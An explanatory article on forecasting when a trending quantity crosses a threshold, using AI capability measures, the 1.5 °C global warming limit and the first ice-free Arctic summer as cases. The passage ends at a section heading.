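# Forecasting when AI capabilities cross a threshold, when the causes are slow or hidden

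## Trend, variability and hidden drivers in a threshold forecast

A threshold forecast predicts when a measured quantity will reach a stated level. That level is the threshold, which AI forecasters often call a milestone, and the date the quantity reaches it is the crossing time. Climate scientists forecast the year global warming will pass 1.5 °C, energy analysts the year solar modules will fall below a given price, and AI researchers the year a system will be able to do a month of a programmer's work unaided. These forecasts use the same arithmetic and are prone to most of the same errors, but they draw on records of very different lengths. Temperature series go back to 1850, while the best-known AI series starts in 2019.

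### What goes into a forecast

A threshold needs a crossing rule, which defines what counts as reaching it. The calendar year 2024 was the first above 1.5 °C, and the EU's Copernicus Climate Change Service considers it virtually certain that 2026 will be the second, according to WAM's *Copernicus predicts 2026 to be second-warmest year on record* (2026). Neither year counts as a breach of the Paris Agreement limit. POST's *Understanding the 1.5°C global warming level*, a briefing for the UK Parliament, explains that climate scientists judge long-term warming by a 20-year average, and that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change dates the crossing to the midpoint of that period. Two people who agree on every recorded temperature can therefore give crossing times years apart if one uses single years and the other uses 20-year averages.

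The long average separates the trend from the variability. The trend is the lasting change, while variability is the temporary fluctuation that arises inside the system. El Niño, a recurrent warming of the tropical Pacific, is the standard example of variability. POST expects the strong one now developing to temporarily lift global temperature 0.1 to 0.2 °C above the trend. Measurement error is the difference between the true value and the recorded one. The World Meteorological Organization's figure for 2024 was 1.55 °C, plus or minus 0.13, as Scientific American reported. Averaging over many years reduces the effect of variability, but not of an error that recurs every year, such as a pre-industrial baseline set slightly too low.

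AI forecasters tend to use a looser rule and count a threshold as crossed when the first system reaches it. This is partly reasonable, because an AI system that can do a task usually remains able to do it, whereas a hot year passes. But the rule is vulnerable to measurement error. When evaluators test dozens of systems, the highest score will often belong to one that got lucky on the test.

### A worked example

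Take a quantity that stands 2 units below its threshold and rises by 0.2 units a year. The trend crosses in 2 / 0.2 = 10 years. In general, a quantity at distance D below the threshold and rising at rate r needs

$$T = D / r$$

years to get there. Suppose the forecaster is unsure of the rate. A rate of 0.15 gives 13.3 years and a rate of 0.25 gives 8. The range is lopsided: the same misjudgement of 0.05 costs 3.3 years on the slow side and only 2 on the fast side, because the rate sits in the denominator. Slow trends therefore produce wide ranges of dates. The climate scientists Hawkins and Sutton (2012), in *Time of emergence of climate signals*, saw this happen when they asked 15 climate models in which year local warming would stand out from natural variability. Under the lowest of three emissions scenarios temperatures rose more gradually, and the models' crossing times spread out.

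With a fluctuation of 0.3 units above the trend, a single reading reaches the threshold in year 8.5, 1.5 years early, while the trend is still 0.3 units below it. The trend has not changed, so a forecaster who defines the crossing by a lasting average will still give year 10.

The 1.5 years come from dividing 0.3 by 0.2. **Dividing any error in level by the slope gives the error in date**, whether the error comes from a fluctuation, a faulty instrument or a slightly misplaced threshold. POST puts the rise in human-induced warming at 0.27 °C from 2016 to 2025, or about 0.027 °C a year. At that rate, El Niño's 0.1 to 0.2 °C equals roughly four to seven years of warming, and the measurement error of 0.13 °C equals nearly five.

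Unlike errors in the level, errors in the slope shift the forecast date more when the threshold is farther away. If the threshold is 4 units away instead of 2, the rates of 0.15 and 0.25 put the crossing 26.7 and 16 years away, so the gap between the two dates doubles from 5.3 to 10.7 years. The fluctuation of 0.3 still shifts the date by only 1.5 years. A forecaster should therefore worry mostly about the level when the threshold is close and mostly about the slope when it is far away.

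### How researchers measure AI capability

AI capability has no standard scale, so researchers usually measure it with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Percentage scores are awkward for long forecasts because they stop at 100, and the harder benchmark that replaces the old one has its own scale. Researchers have built two measures that can track progress for longer.

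The time horizon is a measure of AI capability that METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced in 2025. METR records how long skilled people need for each of a set of software tasks. An AI system's time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a time horizon of about 4 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, stress that the horizon is a statistical estimate inferred from successes and failures, unlike a physical reading such as the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air.

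The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can draw on far more evidence because it is not tied to an outside unit such as human time, but that this also makes it harder to interpret, since an ECI point, unlike an hour, has no everyday meaning.

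The quantity a forecast tracks can matter more than the curve fitted to it. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of the tasks that AI completes in real research work at OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and success is harder to check. If he is right, "an AI that can do a month-long task" has at least two crossing times, one on benchmarks and one in real research work, and a forecast that does not name its quantity could mean either.

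Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the trend is a straight line only on a logarithmic scale, where the slope is the number of doublings per year and an error in level is a ratio. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) estimated a doubling time of around seven months and concluded that even a tenfold error in the horizons would move the arrival dates by only about two years. The level-to-date rule gives the same answer, since a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which take 23 months at seven months each. The trend has since become steeper. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports from METR's update of November 2026 that the best systems now manage tasks of about a working week and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. At that rate, a tenfold error would move the dates by about one year.

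This robustness does not extend to the slope itself. In January 2026 METR (2026) changed its set of tasks and re-estimated the old systems. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. These changes came from the measurement, since the AI systems were the same. The rise for GPT-5 is about 0.6 of a doubling, or less than two months, but the new slope moves the forecast date for a threshold ten doublings away 200 days earlier. The problem may be getting worse. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

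### Drivers and the three sources of uncertainty

Extending a straight line through past readings to make a forecast assumes that whatever produced the line will continue. A driver is a cause that moves the trend. The main driver of global temperature is greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. AI capabilities have several drivers. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Another is better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. The others are the data a model learns from and new training methods, such as practice on tasks with checkable answers, which can raise performance where more text would not.

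Compute is the driver with the best public record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) rates its trend a highly reliable signal, but notes that compute is "necessary but not sufficient" for capability. Many forecasts leave out the drivers and extend the capability trend itself. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a single capability scale, similar to the ECI, on which the frontier rises 0.55 units a year, and projects a gain of 1.65 units over three years. The paper acknowledges that its method does not account for what drives the trend, and that the trend might slow, or might speed up if AI systems begin to help with AI research.

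Climate scientists have a useful way of sorting what can go wrong. Hawkins and Sutton (2009), in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions*, compared 15 climate models under three emissions scenarios and split the uncertainty of a prediction into three sources:

- **Internal variability** is the natural fluctuation of the climate, which can reverse the long-term trend for a decade or so.
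- **Model uncertainty** is the disagreement between models about how the climate responds to the same drivers.
- **Scenario uncertainty** concerns the future of the drivers themselves, above all how much greenhouse gas people will emit.

The scheme carries over to AI fairly well. Variability is the scatter of individual releases around the trend, which depends on how each training run turned out and when the company chose to launch. Model uncertainty covers how much capability a given increase in compute or research effort will produce, and whether the curve is exponential at all. AI forecasters are much worse off here than climate forecasters, whose models rest on physics, because most AI forecasts rest on a fitted line. Scenario uncertainty covers spending, regulation and deliberate restraint. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*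 recounts that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Forecasters could not have told from a curve through past scores whether the industry would do so.

The relative importance of each source of uncertainty depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. For regional temperatures in the next decade, Hawkins and Sutton attribute 40 to 60% of the uncertainty in most regions to internal variability. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty dominates almost everywhere, and by the ninth, scenario uncertainty dominates over much of the globe. The choice of emissions scenario hardly matters for the first 30 years or so because the climate responds to emissions with a delay. AI probably has no comparable delay. A halt to training or a doubling of the budget could plausibly show up in released systems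 within a year or two, so even short forecasts should include scenario uncertainty.

### Hidden drivers and short records

All this assumes that the forecaster can see the drivers. A hidden driver is one that nobody measures or nobody publishes, so outsiders have to infer it from its effects. In the earlier example, a quantity stands 2 units below its threshold and rises by 0.2 a year. Suppose a hidden driver lifts that rate to 0.3 after year 3. The quantity has by then risen 0.6, and the remaining 1.4 takes another 4.7 years, so it crosses the threshold in year 7.7. A forecaster who extrapolated correctly from the first three years would have predicted year 10, which is 2.3 years too late.

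The six years of readings don't show whether a driver has raised the slope of the trend. They run above the old trend by 0.1 in year 4, 0.2 in year 5 and 0.3 in year 6, but this quantity fluctuates by 0.3 anyway. In year 6 it is 0.5 below the threshold. If a driver has raised the slope from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, the remaining 0.5 will take 1.7 years and the crossing will come in year 7.7. If the excess is a long fluctuation that will fade, the trend is really 0.8 below the threshold, still rising at 0.2 a year, and will cross in year 10.

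More data would help, but it takes many years to collect enough for a precise estimate of the trend. If the yearly fluctuations are independent of each other, with a standard deviation of 0.3, a line fitted to five yearly readings has a standard error of about 0.09 in its slope, nearly half the slope itself. With twenty readings, the error falls to about 0.01. Real fluctuations often last for several years, so neighbouring readings are off in the same direction and the true error is larger. Even with more than a century of observations, Hawkins and Sutton called a clean separation of trend and variability "non-trivial".

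The warmth of 2023 to 2025 shows how hard it is to separate trend from variability, even with a long record. The research group Berkeley Earth calculated that, if warming had continued at its 1970–2019 rate, natural variability alone would have had less than a 1-in-100 chance of producing such a spike, according to Hindustan Times' *Global temperatures breach 1.5°C threshold*. This is the chance of the spike given the old trend, not the chance that the old trend still holds, but it is good evidence that something besides the old trend and ordinary fluctuation contributed. Berkeley Earth suspects a loss of low cloud and a fall in aerosol pollution, the fine particles that reflect sunlight. Copernicus lists El Niño and other ocean variability among the main causes. Some of the excess warmth will presumably fade and some will stay, but only data from later years can show how much.

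AI forecasters have to make the same judgement from about one year of data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that the company's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR's figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different choices of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also concedes that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration reflects a slow baseline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating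 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by the old rate, but thinks that the unreleased ones rule this out.

Knowing what drives the acceleration would settle much of this. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, and attributes most of the current speed-up to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research. Outsiders cannot check that reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. KSL reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said publicly that sharing "exactly what is driving the speedup isn't the right thing to do". His reasons, which may be good ones, were that the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster.

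Public information about training compute is also becoming scarcer. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public record for a selected sample of 62 AI systems and found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. The 35 systems with openly available weights all had a compute figure, but none had a METR time horizon. Only seven systems had both, and they are too few and too close together in time to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, data or the test itself.

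## When global warming passes 1.5 °C

Under the Paris Agreement, countries try to keep long-term warming to 1.5 °C above the average for 1850 to 1900. Paddison (2026) reported for CNN, in *Scientists are trying to solve the mystery of whether global warming is speeding up*, that projections have generally put the crossing in the 2030s. In March 2026 Grant Foster, a retired consultant, and Stefan Rahmstorf, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, estimated that it would come earlier, between 2026 and 2029, if warming continued at its recent pace. Unlike most forecasters, they had long records of the causes of much of the variability in global temperature, so they could subtract that variability instead of waiting decades for it to average out.

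### Subtracting the known fluctuations

Three natural causes produce much of the movement from year to year: El Niño and its cold counterpart La Niña, volcanic eruptions, whose particles block sunlight, and small changes in the sun's output. Foster and Rahmstorf, in *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, estimated how strongly each one moves global temperature with this model:

$$x(t) = g(t) + c_V V(t-k_1) + c_N N(t-k_2) + c_S S(t-k_3) + \varepsilon(t)$$

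x(t) is the recorded temperature in month t, and g(t) is the trend. V measures how much sunlight volcanic particles block, N is the sea surface temperature in a central region of the tropical Pacific, and S is the number of sunspots, which stands in for solar output. Each cause has a coefficient c for the size of its effect and a lag k, in months, for the delay. If c_N were 0.1, for example, a temperature 2 °C above normal in that Pacific region would add 0.2 °C to global temperature k₂ months later. The last term, ε, is the remaining noise.

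In a 2011 version of the method, the same two researchers used a straight line for the trend, which worked well for 1979 to 2010. The new version covers 1950 to 2024, and temperatures hardly rose between the 1940s and the 1970s, so a straight line no longer fits. The researchers now let the trend, g(t), take any shape as long as it changes slowly. This restriction lets the model separate the parts of the record, because a slow curve cannot follow a two-year El Niño.

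The trend and the coefficients each depend on the other, so the fit goes in rounds:

1. Draw a smooth curve through the raw temperatures, with the height at each date depending on readings from a window of about 20 years.
2. Subtract the curve from the raw temperatures, and find the coefficients and lags that best explain what remains.
3. Subtract the estimated effects of the three causes from the raw temperatures. The result is a first version of the adjusted series.
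4. Draw a new smooth curve through the adjusted series, subtract it from the raw temperatures, and estimate the coefficients and lags again.

Foster and Rahmstorf repeated the refitting four times, and the final round changed the adjusted temperatures by less than 0.01 °C. They had to repeat it because the first curve is fitted to temperatures that still include the effect of El Niño. Several warm events close together raise that curve, which leaves too little of their warmth above it and makes El Niño's effect look smaller than it is.

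They did this for five datasets, from NASA, NOAA, the British HadCRU group, Berkeley Earth and the European ERA5 project. In all of them, the peaks after the El Niños of 1998, 2016 and 2024 shrank a great deal, but 2023 and 2024 remained the two warmest years on record (Tandon, 2026, *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, reveals study*).

### Testing for a change of slope

The adjusted curves visibly steepen in the last decade or so, but noise can also cause this. Foster and Rahmstorf therefore tried in two ways to reject the hypothesis that temperature since 1970 has followed a straight line plus noise with constant statistical properties.

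One test is to fit a quadratic, a curve that bends evenly over the whole period, instead of a straight line, and check whether the bend is larger than noise would produce. Noise is hard to rule out because neighbouring readings tend to be off in the same direction, so a run of warm years at the end can look like a bend. The usual correction assumes that each fluctuation carries over a fixed fraction of the one before. Foster and Rahmstorf considered this insufficient for temperature and used a stricter noise model, ARMA(1,1), in which correlations can last longer.

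The other test looks for a change point, a date at which the slope changes. It fits two straight lines that meet at a date t_c:

$$x(t) = \begin{cases} \alpha + \beta t & t \le t_c \\ \alpha + \beta t + \Delta\beta\,(t - t_c) & t > t_c \end{cases}$$

The slope is β before the change point t_c and β + Δβ after it. If t_c had been chosen before seeing the data, a standard test could check whether Δβ divided by its standard error is larger than about 2. But the computer tries every possible date and keeps the one where the change looks most convincing, which makes a false alarm more likely. If twenty dates were tested independently, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be 64%. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual increase is smaller, but a cut-off of 2 is still much too lenient.

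Simulation solves this. The computer generates many artificial temperature series with a straight trend and realistic noise, finds the best change point in each, and scores how convincing that false change point looks. The cut-off for 95% confidence is the score that only 5% of the artificial series exceed. Analysts who look for a change of slope in AI capability indices also pick the date after seeing the data, so they need the same correction.

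Neither test detected an acceleration in the raw temperatures at 95% confidence. According to Tandon, a 2024 study led by Claudie Beaulieu applied the same change-point method without first removing the effect of El Niño, and likewise concluded that a recent surge was not yet detectable. In the adjusted temperatures, both tests detected an acceleration in all five datasets, the quadratic test with more than 98% confidence and the change-point test with more than 99%. The change-point test placed the change in 2013 or early 2014.

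The result depends on the last two years of data more than Foster and Rahmstorf's conclusion suggests. When they left out 2023 and 2024, the change point was still significant at 95% confidence in the NASA and NOAA data, but not in the other three datasets. They still say there is strong evidence that those two years are not responsible for the significance, because the adjustment had already lowered the temperature for 2024 and, very slightly, for 2023. This argument is fair only if the adjustment removed most of the El Niño heat.

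Their treatment of the noise has held up better. Pasini (2026), in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series*, warned that it could produce spurious change points because it does not properly handle the correlation between successive readings. But when he reanalysed the same adjusted series with another test, the Quandt likelihood ratio, he still found a break around 2013–2014 and a doubled rate of warming afterwards. He used the adjusted series unchanged, so his result does not test the removal of El Niño.

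A more recent paper shows how easily a test for acceleration can go wrong. Jin and Pu claimed in October 2026 that even the unadjusted record now shows a statistically significant doubling of the warming rate, to 0.40 °C per decade in 2011–2025, and projected that warming would pass 1.5 °C by 2028, according to the abstract quoted in *Big if True* (Sinclair, 2026). Zeke Hausfather, a climate scientist at Berkeley Earth, agrees that warming has sped up, but objects in *How not to detect warming acceleration* (2026) that their method would find significant acceleration in many simulated worlds that have none. His own two-line fit to the unadjusted data changes slope in 2012, from 0.18 to 0.35 °C per decade. The later rate is close to what Foster and Rahmstorf get from most of their adjusted series, so the adjustment affects confidence in the acceleration much more than its estimated size.

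### The crossing years

Foster and Rahmstorf extended the later of the two lines until it reached 1.5 °C. If the trend stays straight, the date when the line reaches 1.5 °C is the midpoint of the first 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C, so their crossing rule matches that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Under this rule, nobody will be able to confirm a crossing in 2028 from the record alone until about 2038, when that 20-year period ends.

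| Dataset | Change point | Rate since the change point (°C per decade) | Final rate of the quadratic (°C per decade) | Crossing year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | April 2013 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 2028 |
| NOAA | February 2013 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 2028 |
| HadCRU | January 2014 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 2029 |
| Berkeley Earth | February 2014 | 0.36 ± 0.04 | 0.25 ± 0.03 | 2028 |
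| ERA5 | February 2014 | 0.42 ± 0.05 | 0.29 ± 0.04 | 2026 |

The quadratic, fitted to the same data, gives rates 25 to 31% lower. It has to bend evenly from 1970 onwards, so it cannot steepen suddenly in 2013. Foster and Rahmstorf accept that the two models cannot both be right. They prefer the change-point rates because straight lines fitted to successive 10-year stretches of the data agree with those rates much better. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the 10-year lines use the same adjusted temperatures, and any El Niño heat left in the 2023 and 2024 values would steepen them as well.

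The range from 2026 to 2029 is also narrower than the real uncertainty. Foster and Rahmstorf aligned all five datasets so that the years 1991 to 2020 average 0.88 °C above the pre-industrial level, and an error in that figure would shift every crossing year in the same direction. At 0.36 °C of warming per decade, an error of 0.05 °C would move them by 1.4 years.

As with any nearby threshold, the crossing date depends more on the trend's current level than on its disputed slope. In the NASA data, a crossing in mid-2028 at 0.36 °C per decade puts the trend about 0.13 °C below the threshold at the start of 2025. From that level, a rate of 0.27 °C per decade gives a crossing in late 2029, and even the old rate of about 0.2 °C gives 2031. But if the level is wrong, because the extra warmth since 2013 was only a long fluctuation and the trend has stayed on its old line, the crossing would not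 come until about 2040.

### How well the method removes El Niño

Nathan Lenssen of the Colorado School of Mines thinks the methods are generally sound but the remaining uncertainty is larger than the tests imply. In *How robust is our accelerometer?*, Lenssen (2026) argues that the adjusted series still contains some natural variability, and that Foster and Rahmstorf's significance tests don't account for the uncertainty in removing the rest. That removal relies on estimated coefficients and lags, which could be somewhat wrong.

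Even a little leftover El Niño heat at the end of a short record can affect the trend. If the adjustment left 0.05 °C too much in each of the last two years, a straight line fitted to the eleven yearly values from 2014 to 2024 would be too steep by 0.04 °C per decade. This is nearly half the difference between Foster and Rahmstorf's 0.36 °C per decade and the 0.27 °C per decade that the annual *Indicators of Global Climate Change* report gives for 2015 to 2024. Foster and Rahmstorf name imperfect adjustment as their main limitation and acknowledge that some El Niño heat may remain in 2023 and 2024. Hausfather, who contributed to the *Indicators* estimate, told Tandon that removing El Niño is "more of an art than a science" and that he doubts the higher rate.

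Researchers can also estimate variability from climate models, by comparing warming rates between simulations. Lenssen compared the trends of 2000–2012 and 2013–2025 in the simulations of CMIP6, an international collection of climate models. The average trend rose from 0.18 to 0.30 °C per decade, so warming also accelerates in the models at about this time. But the individual runs vary so much that the two sets of trends overlap, and there is only one run of the real world to observe. In an earlier study that Foster and Rahmstorf discuss, Mark Richardson used model simulations to argue that the standard error estimates are too small, and that robust detection would become possible only from around 2026.

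Few of the critics deny that warming has sped up. Piers Forster of the University of Leeds, who led the *Indicators* report, told Tandon that the studies "broadly point to the same thing", although he prefers the phrase "unprecedented rates of warming" because "accelerating" might imply that the rate will keep increasing. Beaulieu found it reassuring that all five datasets agree, but she thinks the acceleration may be temporary. Their agreement is weaker evidence than five independent confirmations would be, because all five include the same El Niños. The clearest dissenter is Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania, who sees no evidence of any acceleration over the past ten years and attributes the recent spikes to El Niño.

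Lenssen also objects that Foster and Rahmstorf do not identify what caused the acceleration, and without a cause there is little basis for predicting how fast warming will continue. Foster replied in a comment under the article that they had not predicted a crossing by 2030, but had said it would happen *if* warming continued at the pace of the last decade. He agreed that whether it does depends on why the decade warmed so fast. Lenssen himself considers 2030 a reasonable estimate. The cause matters more for predicting what happens after that.

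### Aerosols as a hidden driver

The leading explanation is that the air has become cleaner. Burning coal and heavy fuel oil releases sulphur dioxide, which forms aerosols that reflect sunlight and brighten clouds. For decades this pollution cancelled part of the warming from greenhouse gases, which is also the usual explanation for the flat temperatures between the 1940s and the 1970s. China has since cut its aerosol pollution, and shipping switched to cleaner fuel under rules that took effect in 2020. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries but aerosols wash out within weeks, so cutting this pollution quickly exposes the warming it had masked. This looks like an acceleration in the temperature record, even if greenhouse gases are warming the planet no faster than before.

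The decline in aerosol cooling is about large enough to explain the faster warming. Foster and Rahmstorf cite an estimate that the total human effect on the climate, measured in watts per square metre, grew by 0.4 per decade in 2000–2009 and by 0.6 per decade in 2010–2019, mainly because aerosol cooling declined. If the rate of warming rose in proportion, this 50% increase would take it from 0.2 °C per decade to 0.3. The calculation is rough because the oceans delay the response, but the result agrees with the model average of 0.30 and falls between the 0.27 and 0.36 that the two sides defend. Hausfather also names falling sulphur dioxide as the most likely cause.

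Adding an aerosol term to Foster and Rahmstorf's regression would probably have revealed little. Regression can isolate El Niño's effect on the temperature record because El Niño comes and goes, but aerosol pollution has declined gradually while greenhouse gases have gradually risen. Regression cannot easily separate two slow changes that overlap in time, so g(t) includes the effects of both. Direct measurement would settle how much aerosols contributed, but it is still very uncertain how much aerosol the air contains and how strongly it affects temperature. Foster and Rahmstorf therefore call an acceleration caused by declining aerosols "likely but not settled".

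If cleaner air is the cause, the faster warming will not last indefinitely, because there is only so much pollution to remove. Once the pollution is gone, the rate should fall back towards what greenhouse gases alone produce, but the warming it had been masking will remain. This forecast differs from the usual two, a temporary fluctuation and a permanently steeper trend. Lenssen also mentions that feedbacks in the climate system may be amplifying the warming, in which case the high rate could persist.

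The choice between these explanations hardly changes the forecast for 1.5 °C, but it changes the forecast for 2 °C by 11 years. If warming passes 1.5 °C in 2028, the next half degree would take 14 years at 0.36 °C per decade or 25 years at 0.2 °C per decade, so warming would reach 2 °C in 2042 or 2053.

### What the first year above the line reveals

The 20-year average arrives late, so a forecaster might look for an earlier signal in the first single year above 1.5 °C, which was 2024. In *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within...* (2025), Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler asked how likely such a year is to fall within the first 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C.

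Past thresholds suggested that it would. The first single years above 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 °C all fell inside the first 20-year period that averaged the same level. Bevacqua and colleagues then turned to CMIP6, kept only the models whose warming between 1981 and 2014 was compatible with observations, and counted how often the same thing happened at 1.5 °C under five emissions scenarios:

| Scenario | Emissions | Models | First year falls inside the 20-year period |
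|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1-1.9 | Very stringent cuts | 12 | 75% |
| SSP1-2.6 | Stringent cuts | 26 | 73% |
| SSP2-4.5 | Closest to current policy | 26 | 100% |
| SSP3-7.0 | High | 24 | 100% |
| SSP5-8.5 | Very high | 25 | 96% |

Each model contributed one run, so 75% means nine of twelve runs, and 96% means all but one run. Bevacqua and colleagues caution that these models are not a proper sample of possible climates. They also note that the scenarios start in 2015, so they leave out some recent events, such as the switch to cleaner shipping fuel.

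To see why the answer depends on emissions, they ran an idealised experiment with no climate physics. For each combination of trend and year-to-year scatter, they generated 20,000 artificial temperature series from 1850 to 2200 and counted how often the first year above the threshold fell inside the 20-year period. A steeper trend and a smaller scatter both raised the probability. The probability was at least 99% with the recent trend of 0.026 °C a year and the observed scatter, a standard deviation of 0.084 °C.

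That figure comes from a short calculation. When the 20-year period begins, the trend is about ten years from reaching the threshold, which puts it 0.26 °C below the threshold at the present rate of warming. A year before that period must be more than three standard deviations above the trend to exceed 1.5 °C, and random variation produces such a year only about once in a thousand years.

All this assumes that warming continues. When Bevacqua and colleagues slowed warming to 0.005 °C a year, a fifth of its present rate, immediately after the first year above 1.5 °C, the probability fell to about 50%. With today's trend and scatter, the first year above 1.5 °C typically arrives when the trend is about 0.05 °C short of it. At 0.005 °C a year, the trend rises by about that much in the ten years to the middle of the period, so the average may end up above or below 1.5 °C.

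The inference looks less secure for 2024 than in the typical case, because 2024 was an unusually large outlier. Bevacqua and colleagues cite a best estimate of 1.31 °C for human-caused warming in 2023, which implies about 1.34 °C in 2024, or 0.16 °C below the threshold. For the twenty years from 2024 to average 1.5 °C, human-caused warming has to increase by about 0.016 °C a year, roughly 60% of its present rate. A 40% slowdown would be enough to invalidate the inference, compared with 80% in the typical case. Nothing in current policy suggests even a 40% slowdown, but the 1.31 °C estimate is uncertain (1.1 to 1.7 °C).

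The result sets a latest date for the crossing but not an earliest one. If 2024 lies inside the 20-year period, the period began in 2024 or earlier, so its midpoint comes no later than about 2034. Foster and Rahmstorf's dates fall well within that limit, but so do forecasts of a later crossing.

A companion study by Alex Cannon of Environment and Climate Change Canada used a more demanding signal, twelve consecutive months at or above 1.5 °C. The world completed such a run in June 2024. According to Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, Cannon put the probability that such a run falls within the crossing period at 76% under SSP2-4.5. He also said that in most models the long-term crossing comes before the twelve-month run. It is harder for every month to reach 1.5 °C than for the yearly average to reach it, so these runs tend to occur later, when the trend is higher. Taken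 at face value, this would mean the long-term crossing has already happened.

That reading may be wrong. In the models, such a long run was unusual as early as 2024, and Cannon suggested that they lack some recent influences, such as the shipping rules, the 2022 Tonga eruption and the COVID-19 pandemic. If a temporary influence helped produce the run, the run came earlier relative to the trend than it does in the models, and it is weaker evidence about the long-term average. Robert Rohde of Berkeley Earth, however, expects these influences to be small and told Eos that recent temperatures remain within the models' range.

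### The evidence from 2026

Another strong El Niño developed in 2026, and November was the first month more than 2 °C above the pre-industrial average, at 2.05 °C in the ERA5 data. Hausfather (2026), in *The first month above 2C*, calculates that November was 0.59 °C above the long-term trend, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 °C for the peak months of earlier large El Niños. He warns that datasets have differed by as much as 0.1 °C in recent years, so some may not show November above 2 °C.

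Single months cross a warming threshold years before the 20-year average does. The first month above 1 °C came in March 1990, and the 20-year average reached that level in 2011. The first month above 1.5 °C came in January 2016, and Hausfather expects the average to follow between 2026 and 2029 if recent trends continue. The lag has shortened mainly because warming is faster. A month half a degree above the trend is 25 years ahead of it if the trend rises 0.2 °C per decade, but only about 15 years ahead if it rises 0.34 °C. He extrapolates that the average will reach 2 °C between 2043 and 2047.

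Copernicus expects warming to average more than 1.5 °C over the four years from 2023 to 2026, according to Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). A four-year average smooths out more variability than a single year does, but these four years include two very strong El Niños, so their average is probably above the trend.

The months of 2026 before most of El Niño's heat arrived may be a better guide to the level of the trend. WMO's *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) puts the January to September average at 1.47 °C. The year began with La Niña, which cools the planet, and El Niño had replaced it by June, according to Financial Express' *A hotter planet, a stronger El Nino* (2026). Global temperature lags the tropical Pacific by about three months, so the average includes only a modest part of El Niño's heat. If warming had continued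 at its pre-2013 rate, the trend would now be at about 1.23 °C, and an average of 1.47 °C would be hard to explain. Other estimates of long-term warming are also well above 1.23 °C. The Guardian's *Average global temperatures hit a frightening milestone last month* (2026) gives about 1.4 °C, and Hausfather gives 1.4 to 1.5 °C. A crossing around 2030 therefore looks much more likely than one around 2040.

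The current rate of warming is still uncertain. Hausfather's latest quadratic fit to monthly ERA5 temperatures gives 0.34 °C per decade at the end of the record, while Foster and Rahmstorf's quadratic fit to adjusted ERA5 data up to 2024 gave 0.29. Some of the difference is presumably due to El Niño heat at the end of Hausfather's record. That heat will be difficult to remove, because the El Niño coefficient is estimated from weaker events, and nobody knows whether the effect of a record El Niño grows in proportion to its strength. The years after El Niño fades should be more informative, because the trend will then account for more of the warmth and the correction will be smaller.

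## When the Arctic Ocean is first free of summer ice

Arctic sea ice shrinks to its yearly minimum in September. Scientists call the ocean ice-free when less than 1 million km² remains, rather than none, because the thick ice north of Greenland and Canada should outlast the rest by more than a decade. According to *Projections of an ice-free Arctic Ocean*, a review by Jahn, Holland and Kay (2024), September ice typically covered 5.5 million km² in the 1980s and 3.3 million km² in 2015–2022.

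That leaves 2.3 million km² to lose, and the forecast date depends heavily on which part of the record a forecaster extends. Between 1996 and 2012 the ice shrank by 0.17 million km² a year, which gives a crossing in about 2032. The average loss for 1979–2023, 0.078 million km² a year, gives about 2048. Since 2005 the loss has been only about 0.03 million km² a year, which gives a date in the 2090s. One early forecast, based on extending the loss of ice volume between 1996 and 2007, gave 2016, plus or minus three years.

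Foster and Rahmstorf handled this problem for global temperature by subtracting measured fluctuations from the record. Sea-ice researchers can also run a climate model many times and see how much the date of the first ice-free summer varies.

### Forty runs of one model

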